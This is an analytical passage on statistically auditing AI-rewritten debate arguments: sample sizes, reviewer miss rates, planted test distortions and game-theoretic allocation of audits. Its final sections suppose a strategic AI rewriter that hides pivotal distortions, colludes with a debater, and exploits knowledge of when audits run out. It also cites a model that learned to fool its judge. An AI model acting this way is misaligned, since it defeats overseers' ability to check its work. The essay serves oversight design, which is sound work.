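These limits also depend on how reliably the reviewers spot distortions. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who are told that a treatment had no harmful effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. In an audit, missing half of the distortions has roughly the same effect as checking half as many rewrites. If reviewers catch a fraction $s$ of the distortions they check, the limit becomes $3/(ns)$, which is 6% when $s = 0.5$, or 120 of the 2,000 rewrites.

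### Rates and single distortions

If the number of rewrites grows but the number of audits stays fixed, the 3% limit stays about the same because it depends on the number of audits. The 5% chance of catching a single distortion falls, since it depends on the fraction of rewrites that people audit.

Suppose the organisation runs 2,000 debates in each period instead of 200, producing 20,000 rewrites, but still has time for only 100 audits. The chance of catching one particular distortion falls from 5% to 0.5%, and restoring it to 5% would take 1,000 audits. A clean sample still limits the distortion rate to about 3%, but 3% is now 600 rewrites instead of 60.

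Both results come from the same formula. The detection probability stays the same if $m$ and $B$ change places, so there is a second shortcut alongside the first:

$$P \approx 1-\left(1-\frac{B}{N}\right)^m \qquad\text{and}\qquad P \approx 1-\left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)^B.$$

When the number of distortions, $m$, is fixed, the version on the left is more useful, because an organisation can raise its chance of reaching one only by auditing a larger fraction of the rewrites, $B/N$. When the rate of distortion, $m/N$, is fixed, the version on the right is more useful, because the chance depends on the number of audits, $B$. If 2% of rewrites contain a distortion, 100 audits have about an 87% chance of reaching one whether there are 2,000 rewrites or 20,000, because the number of distortions grows in proportion to the number of rewrites.

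EPPO's sample sizes follow this pattern. For a 95% chance of finding a pest that infests 1% of items, inspectors need to examine 277 items from a shipment of 2,000 and only 298 from a shipment of 200,000. *Assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2017* covers surveys for a parasitic tapeworm, including one of a population of 380,000. A sample of 383, about one in a thousand, was enough for a 95% chance of detecting a 1% infection rate, even with a test that finds only 78% of infections. If only one individual were infected, the same chance of detection would require about 361,000 tests, even with a perfect test.

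A rule such as "audit 5% of everything" is therefore better suited to catching a single distorted rewrite than to detecting distortions that affect a given share of rewrites. EPPO gives figures for trucks on which 10% of the boxes contain an infested item. Inspectors who always open 2% of the boxes have a 34% chance of finding an infested one on a truck with 200 boxes and a 99.8% chance on a truck with 3,000. They would do better to open 27 to 29 boxes on either truck, which gives them a 95% chance. But when only one rewrite is distorted, checking a fixed percentage gives the same chance of catching it however many rewrites there are, though the number to check grows with the total.

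*Missing data as data* gives an everyday version of the argument for fractions. If 99% of a city's residents say they have not been burgled, that is stronger evidence that there were no burglaries than the same answer from 10% of residents. The 1% who haven't answered could still include a victim, but few people are left to ask.

Elections are a closer parallel to debates, since what ultimately matters in both is whether the outcome is right. According to *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016), auditors who check 1,000 paper ballots and find no errors can be 99% confident that fewer than 46 ballots in 10,000 contain one. In one of the paper's examples, however, an error rate of two in 10,000 would be enough to matter, and at that rate a sample of 2,000 ballots would still contain no errors 67% of the time. By the rule of three, auditors would need to check about 15,000 ballots and find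 no errors to rule out that rate with 95% confidence.

### Seventeen audits a quarter

The difference between rates and single events also explains why some proposals for auditing AI work need surprisingly few audits. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) worry that researchers at AI companies may stop understanding the work AI systems do for them. They propose that independent auditors choose pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. A serious gap in understanding counts as a failure, and the team must fix it before any release that depends on the work.

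They calculate how many of these audits it takes to find at least one failure:

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The table doesn't need to include the total amount of research, because Bodkin and colleagues are mainly looking for a systematic loss of understanding, which is a rate. If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits per quarter have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, whether the company produces 500 pieces of research or 50,000.

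By the same calculation, pivotal distortions are much harder to catch. Eight in 2,000 is a rate of 0.4%, and at that rate auditors must check 173 rewrites to have even a 50% chance of finding one. (In a batch of exactly 2,000, the number is slightly smaller, at about 166.) Bodkin and colleagues say that at lower failure rates, auditors need to rely on signs of risk to decide where to look.

The table also rests on two stated assumptions, that auditors choose the work at random and that failures are independent of one another. The second is doubtful in practice. A team that has lost track of one part of its code has probably lost track of others, so failures are likely to cluster.

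Whether clustering matters depends on how the auditors draw their sample. If they draw each piece of work separately from the whole company, they are just as likely to find at least one of 40 failures when all 40 come from one team as when they come from 40 different teams. But if they choose a few teams and examine everything those teams do, they can easily miss the one team that has the problem.

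### Single arguments or whole debates?

Debate audits involve the same choice. With a budget of 100 checks, reviewers can check 100 separate rewrites drawn at random from all 2,000, or they can draw ten of the 200 debates at random and check all ten rewritten arguments in each. Either way, each rewrite has a 5% chance of being checked.

Suppose there are four distortions, all in one debate. Sampling whole debates has a 10 in 200, or 5%, chance of including that debate. Sampling single rewrites has a chance of $1-0.95^4$, or about 18.5%, of including at least one of the four. Both methods find 0.2 distortions on average. Whole-debate sampling finds either all four or none, whereas single-rewrite sampling finds a distortion more often but typically only one, which is usually enough to show that something is wrong.

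If the four distortions are in four different debates, the two methods have nearly the same chance of catching at least one, about 19%. Single sampling is therefore the safer choice when nobody knows whether distortions cluster. EPPO gives similar advice about pests. When inspectors open a few boxes and examine everything inside, clustering always lowers their chance of finding an infestation, so the standard sample sizes give a lower chance of detection than intended.

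There are compromises between the two. These are the chances of reaching at least one of the four distortions in the same debate, with 100 audits each time:

- One argument from each of 100 debates: 20%
- Two arguments from each of 50 debates: 17%
- Five arguments from each of 20 debates: 10%
- All ten arguments from each of ten debates: 5%

Checking one rewritten argument from each of 100 debates is slightly more likely to catch a rare distortion than checking 100 rewrites drawn at random regardless of debate, because the random draw sometimes includes two or more rewrites from the same debate.

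Distortions in debates probably cluster. All ten arguments concern the same question, so a term the rewriter misunderstands in one is likely to come up again. In the medical census, all the notes with the mistaken thumb splint came from one consultation.

Clustering also weakens estimates of the overall rate if reviewers check whole debates. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, explains the standard correction, which is called the design effect:

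$$D = 1 + (b-1)\rho.$$

Here $b$ is the number of items checked in each group. The intracluster correlation, $\rho$, measures how similar items in the same group are. It is zero if they are no more alike than items from different groups, and one if they are all the same. Dividing the number of audits by $D$ gives the number of independent audits that would be equally informative.

Nobody appears to have measured $\rho$ for AI rewrites. It is 0.20 in one of Stevenson's examples, which concerns whether households in a village still use cook stoves that an aid project gave them. If distortions had the same correlation, checking ten arguments per debate would give $D = 2.8$, and 100 audits would provide as much information as about 36 independent ones. If those audits found no distortions, the upper limit on the distortion rate would be roughly 8%, not 3%. Stevenson says that values for non-communicable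 diseases typically lie between 0 and 0.05. At 0.05, the limit would be about 4%.

One good reason to still check some debates in full is that a rewriter may drop two facts that only matter together, like those about the hospital's old machines. If the facts were in different arguments, a random draw of 100 single rewrites includes both affected rewrites only about 0.25% of the time. A draw of ten whole debates includes both 5% of the time, so it is 20 times as likely to reveal the distortion.

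Time is another reason to sample whole debates. Stevenson notes that the main advantage of sampling in groups is practical, since it is easier to test many animals on a few farms than one or two animals on many farms. Similarly, a reviewer who has already read a debate about hospital software can probably check its second argument faster than its first. If the real limit is hours of work, whole-debate sampling may allow more audits, but the time saved would have to be large to make up for the clustering. In the example with four distortions in one debate, auditing 26 individually sampled rewrites gives the same chance of catching a distortion as auditing 100 rewrites sampled as whole debates. Individual sampling would remain the better choice unless each audit took nearly four times as long as it does under whole-debate sampling.

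A full check is also necessary when someone has to vouch for a particular verdict. If one of a debate's ten rewrites is distorted, reviewers who check a single rewrite at random have a 90% chance of missing the distortion.

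## How often does a human reviewer notice a distortion?

A reviewer can miss a distortion even when reading the rewrite beside its original. Nobody appears to have measured reviewer sensitivity, $s$, for debate rewrites. The closest evidence comes from people checking summaries, medical drafts and images, and the results vary widely. In one study of AI drafts, physicians caught about 30% of the errors, while human review of dictated notes removed nearly 90%.

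In the example with eight pivotal distortions, the chance that 100 audits catch at least one falls from 34% to 29% if $s$ is 0.85, and to 11% if $s$ is 0.3.

### Mostly faithful is not faithful

Asking the reviewer whether the rewrite is faithful, yes or no, is probably a bad way to run an audit, though it is the easiest. Researchers who evaluate AI summaries usually call a summary faithful only if the source document supports every sentence, but most of their datasets contain just one overall human label per summary. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people who give such a label accept a summary when most of its sentences are right.

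Five open AI models marked each sentence in about 22,000 summaries from four benchmarks (AggreFact-CNN, AggreFact-Other, DiverSumm and HaluEval) as supported (1) or unsupported (0). Each summary then got two scores, the minimum of its marks and the mean. The minimum is 0 if any sentence is unsupported, which is the strict rule. The mean gives partial credit, so a three-sentence summary with one error scores 0.67. If people follow the strict rule, their labels should track the minimum more closely than the mean.

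On AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, the human labels correlated better with the mean for all five models, by up to 0.12. On the other two benchmarks, they correlated better with the mean for three of the five.

The AI models' error rates were too low to explain this pattern. A single mistaken flag from a model turns a good summary's minimum into 0 but barely moves its mean, so unreliable models would favour the mean even if people were strict. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by comparing the models' marks with a person's on 492 sentences, and found error rates of up to 29%.

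Human annotators had labeled some summaries "faithful" even though all five models had flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% of the human-approved summaries in AggreFact-CNN, 7% in DiverSumm, 14% in HaluEval and 40% in AggreFact-Other. A person reread a sample of 78 sentences that all five models had flagged and found that 61 were real errors.

The study is limited because AI models stood in for people at the sentence level, the manual checks were small, and some of the confirmed errors were stray website text that had leaked into a summary. It also doesn't show what share of all errors people miss, so it gives no value for $s$. But it is good evidence that an overall label can hide a local error, such as one reversed claim in a rewrite that gets the other 29 right. A pivotal distortion may be an error of this kind.

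Reviewers should therefore judge each claim separately and fail a rewrite if any claim fails. Judging whole sentences isn't enough, because Zhang and colleagues found that people also average within a sentence, accepting it even though one part is unsupported. For example, "The update is safe if remote access is off" needs two entries on the reviewer's list, one for the claim and one for its condition.

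The list of claims should come from the original, because the rewrite doesn't contain the claims that were dropped. Listing facts first also helped AI checkers notice omissions in medical notes. The reviewer then needs to check the rewrite against the original to catch anything the rewriter added.

### When errors are rare

People are worse at finding things that they seldom see. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to it with an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did (described in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Psychologists have since found the effect in screening baggage, spotting driving hazards and reading mammograms, and among trained professionals as well as students.

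A simple model helps to show what changes. Suppose that each rewrite gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it looks. The impressions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for faithful rewrites and on $d'$ for distorted ones. The reviewer reports a distortion whenever the impression is above a threshold $t$. Then

$$s = \Phi(d' - t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad a = \Phi(-t),$$

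where $a$ is the false-alarm rate, the probability of reporting a distortion in a faithful rewrite, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. If $d' = 2$ and $t = 1$, the reviewer catches 84% of distortions and raises false alarms on 16% of faithful rewrites. Moving the threshold to 2 cuts false alarms to 2%, but the reviewer now catches only half of the distortions, although their ability to tell the two kinds apart, $d'$, is the same as before.

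People seem to need more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards answering "absent" when targets were rare, with no reliable change in the ability to tell targets from non-targets ($d'$). The largest shifts came from small studies, so the true effect may be smaller than the average. Reviewers also tend to stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing.

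Boredom may explain a lot of this. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. Auditing real arguments is less monotonous, but spreading 100 audits over many short sessions would still be sensible.

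### Seven reviewers can be worse than one

Asking several people and taking the majority view can make detection worse. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them, and the majority verdict of seven students missed even more.

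This follows from the arithmetic of voting. If each of three independent reviewers notices a distortion with probability $s$, the majority notices it with probability

$$s^3 + 3s^2(1-s),$$

which is less than $s$ whenever $s$ is below one half. Three reviewers who each notice 40% of distortions notice only 35% by majority vote.

For rare and serious errors, it makes more sense to investigate whenever even one reviewer objects. The same three reviewers would then catch 78%, if their mistakes are independent. They probably aren't, since a subtle distortion is hard for everybody to notice. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers tended to miss the same targets as their partners.

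A second full reading also uses up half of the budget. Suppose the organisation has two people read each selected rewrite, so that its 100 readings cover only 50 rewrites. Even with independent mistakes, the chance of catching one particular distortion is

$$\frac{f}{2}\left[1-(1-s)^2\right] = fs\left(1-\frac{s}{2}\right),$$

which is always lower than the $fs$ it would get from reading 100 different rewrites once. At $s = 0.5$ the figures are 1.9% and 2.5%. Second readings are better spent on rewrites where the first reader has already found something.

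### How far does image search carry over to text?

This evidence is indirect. People in these experiments searched an image for a few seconds, usually for one kind of shape. An auditor may take several minutes to compare two texts, and the original shows what the rewrite ought to say. The size of the effect could easily be different, so the 30% and 51% miss rates should not be used as estimates of $1-s$.

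Checking whether two photographs show the same person is a closer parallel, because it is also a comparison. Caruso and colleagues cite a face-matching experiment by Papesh and colleagues in which rare mismatches produced the low-prevalence effect only if people learned after each answer whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues also found in their own analysis that feedback after every trial increased the threshold shift, presumably because people who are repeatedly told they were right to report nothing learn to expect nothing. Auditors get no such feedback, since nobody knows the right answer at the time, so there is reason to expect a weaker effect in audits.

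But the students sorting blood cells also had no feedback during the main part of the experiment, and they still missed half of the cancers. They did know in advance how rare the cancers were. So an organisation could cause its reviewers to miss some distortions just by telling them that the rewriter is 99.9% faithful.

What reviewers have to report also affects how rare distortions seem to them. If the earlier guesses are right, one rewrite in five contains some distortion, but only one in 250 contains a pivotal one. Reviewers who report only pivotal distortions will hardly ever report anything. If they report every distortion and then grade its importance, they will find something fairly often, which should keep them from assuming that every rewrite is fine.

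Seeing some distortions frequently may not help reviewers notice every other kind. In a baggage-screening experiment that Chen and Howe describe, people found a rare tool more often when other tools appeared frequently, but frequent water bottles did not help them find a rare gun.

### Remedies with a mixed record

Making people wait before they answer doesn't eliminate the low-prevalence effect, and neither does showing them half of the display at a time. Changing what people expect to see has worked better.

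Epping and colleagues tried this on an online platform where people label medical images. Of the images that needed labels, 20% showed cancerous cells. The researchers mixed in other images on which people got feedback, and made either 20% or 50% of these cancerous. They also asked some people for a yes or no and others for a probability. Using the 50% mix for feedback and asking for probabilities both reduced misses. Correcting the combined ratings for systematic bias, measured on images with known answers, improved them further.

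An audit could use the probability ratings with little extra work. The reviewer would estimate how likely it is that a claim has changed, rather than decide whether it has, and any claim rated above, say, 20% would go to another reader. Reviewers could then record a 30% suspicion even if they would never make a formal accusation based on it.

Planting items with known answers is another option. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. In one block they mixed 50 planted displays, with feedback, into the 250 ordinary ones, and the students found more of the real targets. False alarms stayed around 2% or less. In later experiments the benefit went mainly to targets that resembled the planted ones. Planting reversed relations may therefore do little to help reviewers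 notice dropped conditions.

Chen and Howe's own experiments were less encouraging. At BreastScreen Victoria, an Australian screening service, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles any disagreement. Chen and Howe tested whether one reader could do better by spending the time saved on extra images that always contained a target. These catch trials raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In a laboratory version with simulated tumours, people using catch trials found more targets than people using double reading, but they also raised more false alarms, and $d'$ was about the same. Chen and Howe concluded they could not recommend a clinical trial. Each experiment had only seven pairs of initial readers, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

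Attempts to motivate people have had similar results. Kunar and colleagues falsely told some participants that they were missing about 40% of the cancers in a set of mammograms and that most people missed 20%. These participants then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and $d'$ did not improve. Signing a pledge to do one's best helped people search for letters but not for cancers. Emphasising the medical importance of the task, which requires no deception, did reduce missed cancers.

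Most of these remedies seem to lower the reviewer's threshold for flagging a distortion without making distortions easier to see. A lower threshold is probably still worth having in a debate audit, because a false alarm takes a few minutes of another reader's time, while nobody is likely to look again at a distortion the reviewer missed. It is a poor tradeoff in cancer screening, where each false alarm means a frightened patient and more tests.

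### What physicians miss in AI drafts

The most relevant experiment on text is by Biro and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025). PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summarises the design. Twenty primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed them.

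According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors in the drafts. Between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Three quarters of the physicians still considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the physicians sent at least one reply containing an error.

The rarity of errors can't explain much of this, since 22% of the drafts were faulty. A likelier explanation is that the physicians were trying to answer patients, and the draft already looked like an answer. A debate reviewer's only job is to look for distortions, with the original alongside. I expect debate reviewers to catch more than 25% to 35% of distortions, but no experiment shows how many more.

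Human review can also work well. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech-recognition errors often look odd on the page, whereas a distorted argument can read well. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from the draft removed the false entry, and the sixth, the least experienced, left it in. This was a single error, so it is weak evidence of how often physicians would catch others.

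It isn't clear whether omissions are harder to notice than other errors. *For the record* suggests that they are, because a reader has to recognise what is missing. But Fox and colleagues report that physicians in a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues, apparently the same one, caught omissions about as often as objective errors. The physicians had no list of what each reply should contain. A debate reviewer can make such a list from the original, so omissions should be easier for them to find than for the physicians.

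### Many quick audits or a few thorough ones?

Reviewer sensitivity also depends on how much time each audit gets. Lijo (2026) measured this in *Counting the Bandages* with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short briefs containing nine financial figures. Each defective brief had one wrong figure, and the reviewer could look up only a limited number of lines in the companies' accounts. It caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Each level had 25 defective briefs, so the first two percentages are rough.

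Lijo warns that the experiment's results are not direct evidence about people, but they usefully illustrate the choice an organisation has to make. Suppose that every rewrite contains nine claims, that all claims take equally long to check, and that human reviewers would have the same success rates. A budget of 100 thorough audits then amounts to 900 claim checks, which the organisation could instead spread over more of its 2,000 rewrites.

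| Claims checked per rewrite | Rewrites audited | Reviewer sensitivity | Chance of catching one particular distortion | The same chance if reading time counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 32% | 14.4% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 300 | 48% | 7.2% | 4.8% |
| 9 | 100 | 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

A reviewer has to read an argument before checking any claim in it, and the fourth column leaves out that reading time. The last column includes it, assuming that reading takes as long as checking three claims and that the budget is 1,200 units of time. That budget still allows 100 thorough audits, but only 300 audits of one claim or 200 audits of three claims. Quick audits look almost three times as good as thorough ones in the fourth column, but this advantage disappears in the last. If reading takes any longer, thorough audits do better.

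Quick audits also rely on the reviewer guessing where to look. With a single lookup, Lijo's reviewer found the error 32% of the time, about twice the 15% expected from a random choice. If the reviewer had chosen at random, the 14.4% in the table would fall to less than 7%, even before counting reading time. Across the different lookup limits, the reviewer caught the error 89% of the time when the wrong figure belonged to another company in the same brief and so appeared twice, compared with 44% to 67% for other kinds of error.

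Thorough audits also have an advantage in debate, because some distortions matter only in combination, and a reviewer who checks one claim will miss the combination. It is probably best to make most audits thorough and use quick ones only where the arguments are short or the reviewer already knows the debate.

Reviewers should not decide how thorough to be. In another of Lijo's tests, 30% of the briefs contained an error, but the reviewer's instructions gave the rate as 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, it missed no errors. The instructions also set out the costs of checking and of mistakes, so the reviewer was partly calculating whether checking was worthwhile. People are also tempted to skip checks on work they believe is reliable, and a form that requires an answer for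 every claim makes skipping harder.

### More false alarms than findings

Suppose reviewers wrongly report a pivotal distortion in 5% of the rewrites that don't contain one. A hundred audits will then produce about five mistaken findings. If one of the 2,000 rewrites has a real pivotal distortion, the audits have a 5% chance of including it and, with $s = 0.5$, a 2.5% chance of catching it. Mistaken findings would outnumber real ones by 200 to one on average. With eight real distortions, the ratio would still be 25 to one.

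An organisation that acted on every report would spend nearly all its effort on faithful rewrites. It might retrain a good rewriter or reverse correct verdicts.

Having a second person check each report takes little time, since there are only about five. Suppose this second reader confirms 90% of the real distortions and, independently of the first reviewer, 5% of the false alarms. With eight pivotal distortions among the 2,000 rewrites, the audits would produce an average of 0.18 confirmed distortions and 0.25 wrongly confirmed false alarms. A confirmed report would then be right about 42% of the time, up from 4% without the check. That would justify a closer look at the debate, but not automatically overturning its verdict.

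The assumption of independence is weakest when the original is ambiguous, as in "The update did not work on all the machines". If the rewrite says the update failed on some machines, careful reviewers can disagree. One who read the original that way will see no change, while one who thought it meant every machine will report a distortion. A second reader who sees a reviewer's report before the original will tend to interpret the sentence as that reviewer did.

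It would be better if the second reader wrote down what the original claims before seeing the rewrite or the report. If the two readers understood the original sentence differently, it is probably ambiguous, and the report should be upheld if the rewrite keeps only one of the meanings. A third person can decide the remaining disagreements, as in breast screening.

Readers may also disagree about whether a distortion is pivotal, but written rules should reduce that disagreement. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of medical details without a rubric, their agreement was only 0.18 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric it was 0.66, although the models and the details were also different. Two clinicians used the same rubric to grade separate sets of findings. Their grades matched the existing ones in 25 of 32 cases and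 were never more than one grade away.

### Planting distortions to measure s

An organisation can measure $s$ itself instead of borrowing a value from radiology or from physicians answering messages. It can plant distortions in some rewrites, mix them with the ordinary audits, and count how many its reviewers catch. Becker and colleagues describe a similar system in airports, Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of fictitious weapons to the X-rays of real bags. Screeners learn immediately when they have spotted one, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain.

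If reviewers catch $h$ of $k$ planted distortions, their estimated detection rate is $h/k$. A precise estimate requires many planted distortions. Catching 10 out of 20 gives an estimate of 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from 27% to 73%. Catching 50 out of 100 narrows the interval to between 40% and 60%.

Every planted item also takes the place of a real audit. If 20 of the 100 audits are planted, reviewers check only 80 real rewrites, and the sampling rate falls from 5% to 4%. If they find no distortions in those 80, the upper limit on the rate of pivotal distortions is 7.5% assuming $s = 0.5$, but about 14% if $s$ is actually 0.27. Pooling the planted items from five periods would give a much better estimate of $s$, as long as the reviewers and their instructions stay the same.

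The planted distortions have to be as hard to spot as real ones, because crude ones will make reviewers look better than they are. Lijo gives the same warning about seeded errors in general. Good sources include distortions confirmed in earlier audits and small edits to real rewrites, such as removing a single condition. Auditors should record detection rates separately for each kind of distortion, such as reversals, omissions and hardened claims, because a reviewer might catch nearly every reversal and hardly any dropped conditions. An average across the kinds would then be misleading unless the planted distortions had the same mix of kinds as real ones.

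Planted items also change the reviewers' behaviour. If a fifth of the rewrites in a session contain a planted distortion, reviewers will expect distortions and will probably catch more of the real ones too. That is welcome, but the estimated detection rate then applies only to sessions that contain planted items, so every session should have some. The organisation also has to make sure the judge never receives the planted version.

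Reviewers can check the estimate against real distortions. Suppose two people independently audit the same 50 rewrites, and the second finds eight distortions that a later discussion confirms. If the first person found four of those eight, their estimated sensitivity is about 50%. This estimate will usually be too high, because the distortions one person notices tend to be easy for anyone to notice.

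## Can a strategic rewriter place distortions where audits rarely look?

The calculations so far have assumed that distortions are accidental and equally likely to affect trivial and pivotal claims. A strategic rewriter instead chooses which claims to distort based on how the organisation allocates its audits. This doesn't require anything like human malice. If training happened to reward a rewriter whenever a certain side won, it might learn to distort only the few claims that decide debates.

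This behaviour is hypothetical but worth planning for, because models tend to learn during training to exploit whatever weaknesses a procedure has. Kenton and colleagues' model, for example, learned to fool its judge.

### Who chooses the distortion?

Suppose the rewriter is strategic and both debaters are honest. The originals are then reliable records of what the debaters meant, so a reviewer can catch a distortion by comparing the rewrite with its original. Distortions go undetected only because reviewers compare few pairs and sometimes miss distortions in the pairs they do compare.

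A strategic debater with an honest rewriter has much less control. It writes the original but not the rewrite, and it can affect only its own debates. Over a long training run, it might learn that the rewriter tends to strengthen some ambiguous sentences. A reviewer can still catch the change, and the organisation can remove most of the incentive to write such sentences by making sure the rewriter preserves ambiguities. If the debater lies in the original, a faithful rewrite repeats the lie, so an audit rightly finds no distortion and it is the opponent's job to expose the lie.

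Distortions are hardest to guard against when the rewriter cooperates with one debater. A debater that benefits from a distortion has no reason to complain about it, and can write the original so that a pivotal claim looks unimportant to whoever chooses what to audit. The two systems don't have to exchange messages, because copies of the same model may be able to predict each other's behaviour. Using unrelated models for the two jobs should make cooperation less likely, but can't rule it out.

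### One distortion instead of fifty

If every rewrite has the same 5% chance of an audit, no rewrite is a safer place for a distortion than any other. Even a rewriter that knew the whole procedure, except the result of the random draw, could not lower that chance. It might still gain by choosing a kind of distortion that reviewers often miss, which is one more reason to measure reviewer sensitivity separately for each kind.

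The rewriter can, however, choose to make only pivotal distortions. By the earlier guess, only one in 50 distorted rewrites contains a pivotal distortion, so a rewriter that made errors at random would distort about 50 rewrites for every verdict it put at risk. An audit of 100 out of 2,000 rewrites would have about a 93% chance of including at least one of those 50. A strategic rewriter can put the same verdict at risk by distorting a single rewrite, which has a 5% chance of being audited.

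Under uniform random sampling, a rewriter can't place distortions where audits are less likely, but it loses little if it distorts only the most valuable claim. If an uncaught distortion is worth $v$ to the rewriter, the expected gain is $v(1-fs)$, where $f$ is the sampling rate and $s$ is reviewer sensitivity. With $f = 5\%$, the rewriter keeps on average 95% of the value if reviewers notice every distortion and 97.5% if they notice half.

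### Inspection games and audit games

Game theorists have studied this kind of problem since the 1960s, when they began to analyse arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field, which also covers accounting and environmental surveillance. An inspection game has an inspector with limited resources and an inspected party that may break the rules and manipulate the data to hide it. The inspected party chooses how many violations to commit based on what the inspector is likely to do, whereas ordinary statistics treats that number as an unknown fact of nature.

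Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, analyse a simple version of this problem. A factory manager can start polluting at any moment in a fixed period, and an inspector can visit once. Any undetected pollution is discovered at the end of the period. The inspector tries to minimise the time between the start of the pollution and its discovery, and the manager tries to maximise it.

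If the inspector always comes halfway through the period, the manager can start polluting just after the visit and continue for the remaining half. No other fixed time does better, because an earlier visit leaves more time after it and a later visit leaves more time before it. If the inspector draws the time at random from the best distribution and never makes a mistake, the expected delay falls to $1/e$, or about 37% of the period. If the inspector misses half of the violations but raises no false alarms, Rothenstein and Zamir's formulas give an expected delay of about 61%.

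In their model, an inspector can also give information away. The manager doesn't normally know when the inspector visits, but a false alarm reveals that the only visit is over, and the manager starts polluting at once. A rewriter that could tell when the period's hundred audits had run out would be in the same position, so the number of audits remaining should stay secret.

It is safer to assume that the rewriter knows how audits are allocated. It may work out the rules over many periods, and rules that still work when they are public don't depend on secrecy. Audit games make this assumption. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources*, by Blocki, Christin and colleagues, models an auditor such as a hospital, whose staff might look at confidential records without a good reason. The auditor commits to a probability of checking each target. The attacker knows these probabilities, but not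 which targets will be checked, and attacks the target with the best expected result for the attacker.

### Putting the audits where the stakes are

An organisation can use the same reasoning to allocate its audits. Let $v_i$ be the stake of rewrite $i$, meaning the loss if a distortion in it goes uncaught, and let $p_i$ be the probability that reviewers audit it. If the rewriter distorts rewrite $i$, the expected loss is $v_i(1-sp_i)$. A strategic rewriter that makes only one distortion will choose the rewrite where this loss is largest. The auditor therefore wants to make the largest loss as small as possible:

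$$\min_{p}\;\max_i\; v_i(1-sp_i), \qquad \text{where}\quad \sum_i p_i = B \quad\text{and}\quad 0 \le p_i \le 1.$$

Start with no audits at all. The worst loss is then the largest stake, so the first share of the budget should go to the rewrites with that stake. As their audit probabilities rise, their expected losses fall until they match the next-largest stake. From then on, the budget has to cover both groups, at rates that keep their expected losses equal. The process continues until the audits run out, and every rewrite that receives any audits then has the same expected loss, $t$. Setting $v_i(1-sp_i)=t$ and solving for $p_i$ gives

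$$p_i = \frac{1-t/v_i}{s} \quad\text{if } v_i > t, \qquad p_i = 0 \quad\text{otherwise.}$$

The threshold $t$ is set so that the audit probabilities add up to the budget $B$. No probability can exceed 1, and even a rewrite that is always audited has an expected loss of $v_i(1-s)$, because the reviewer may miss the distortion. Only a better reading or a second one can reduce that loss.

Liu and Shen use an equivalent rule in *The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games*. Suppose an attacker gains $R$ from a target nobody audits, receives $P$ if the auditor catches it, and can expect at most $m$ from any target. The auditor should check the target with probability $(R-m)/(R-P)$ if $R$ is greater than $m$, and never check it otherwise. When a caught distortion gains the rewriter nothing, $P$ is zero and the rule becomes $1-m/R$, which matches the formula above for perfect reviewers. If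 getting caught also carries a penalty, $P$ is negative and fewer audits are enough.

Suppose there are 200 rewrites and ten audits, again a sampling rate of 5%. Twenty rewrites have a stake of 10, and the other 180 have a stake of 1. Reviewers notice every distortion in the rewrites they check, so $s=1$.

With uniform audits, the rewriter distorts a high-stake rewrite, and the expected loss is $10 \times 0.95 = 9.5$. The best allocation assigns all ten audits to the 20 high-stake rewrites, which gives each a 50% chance of an audit and lowers the expected loss to 5. The ordinary rewrites receive no audits because distorting one causes a loss of only 1, so a rewriter limited to a single distortion would still choose a high-stake rewrite.

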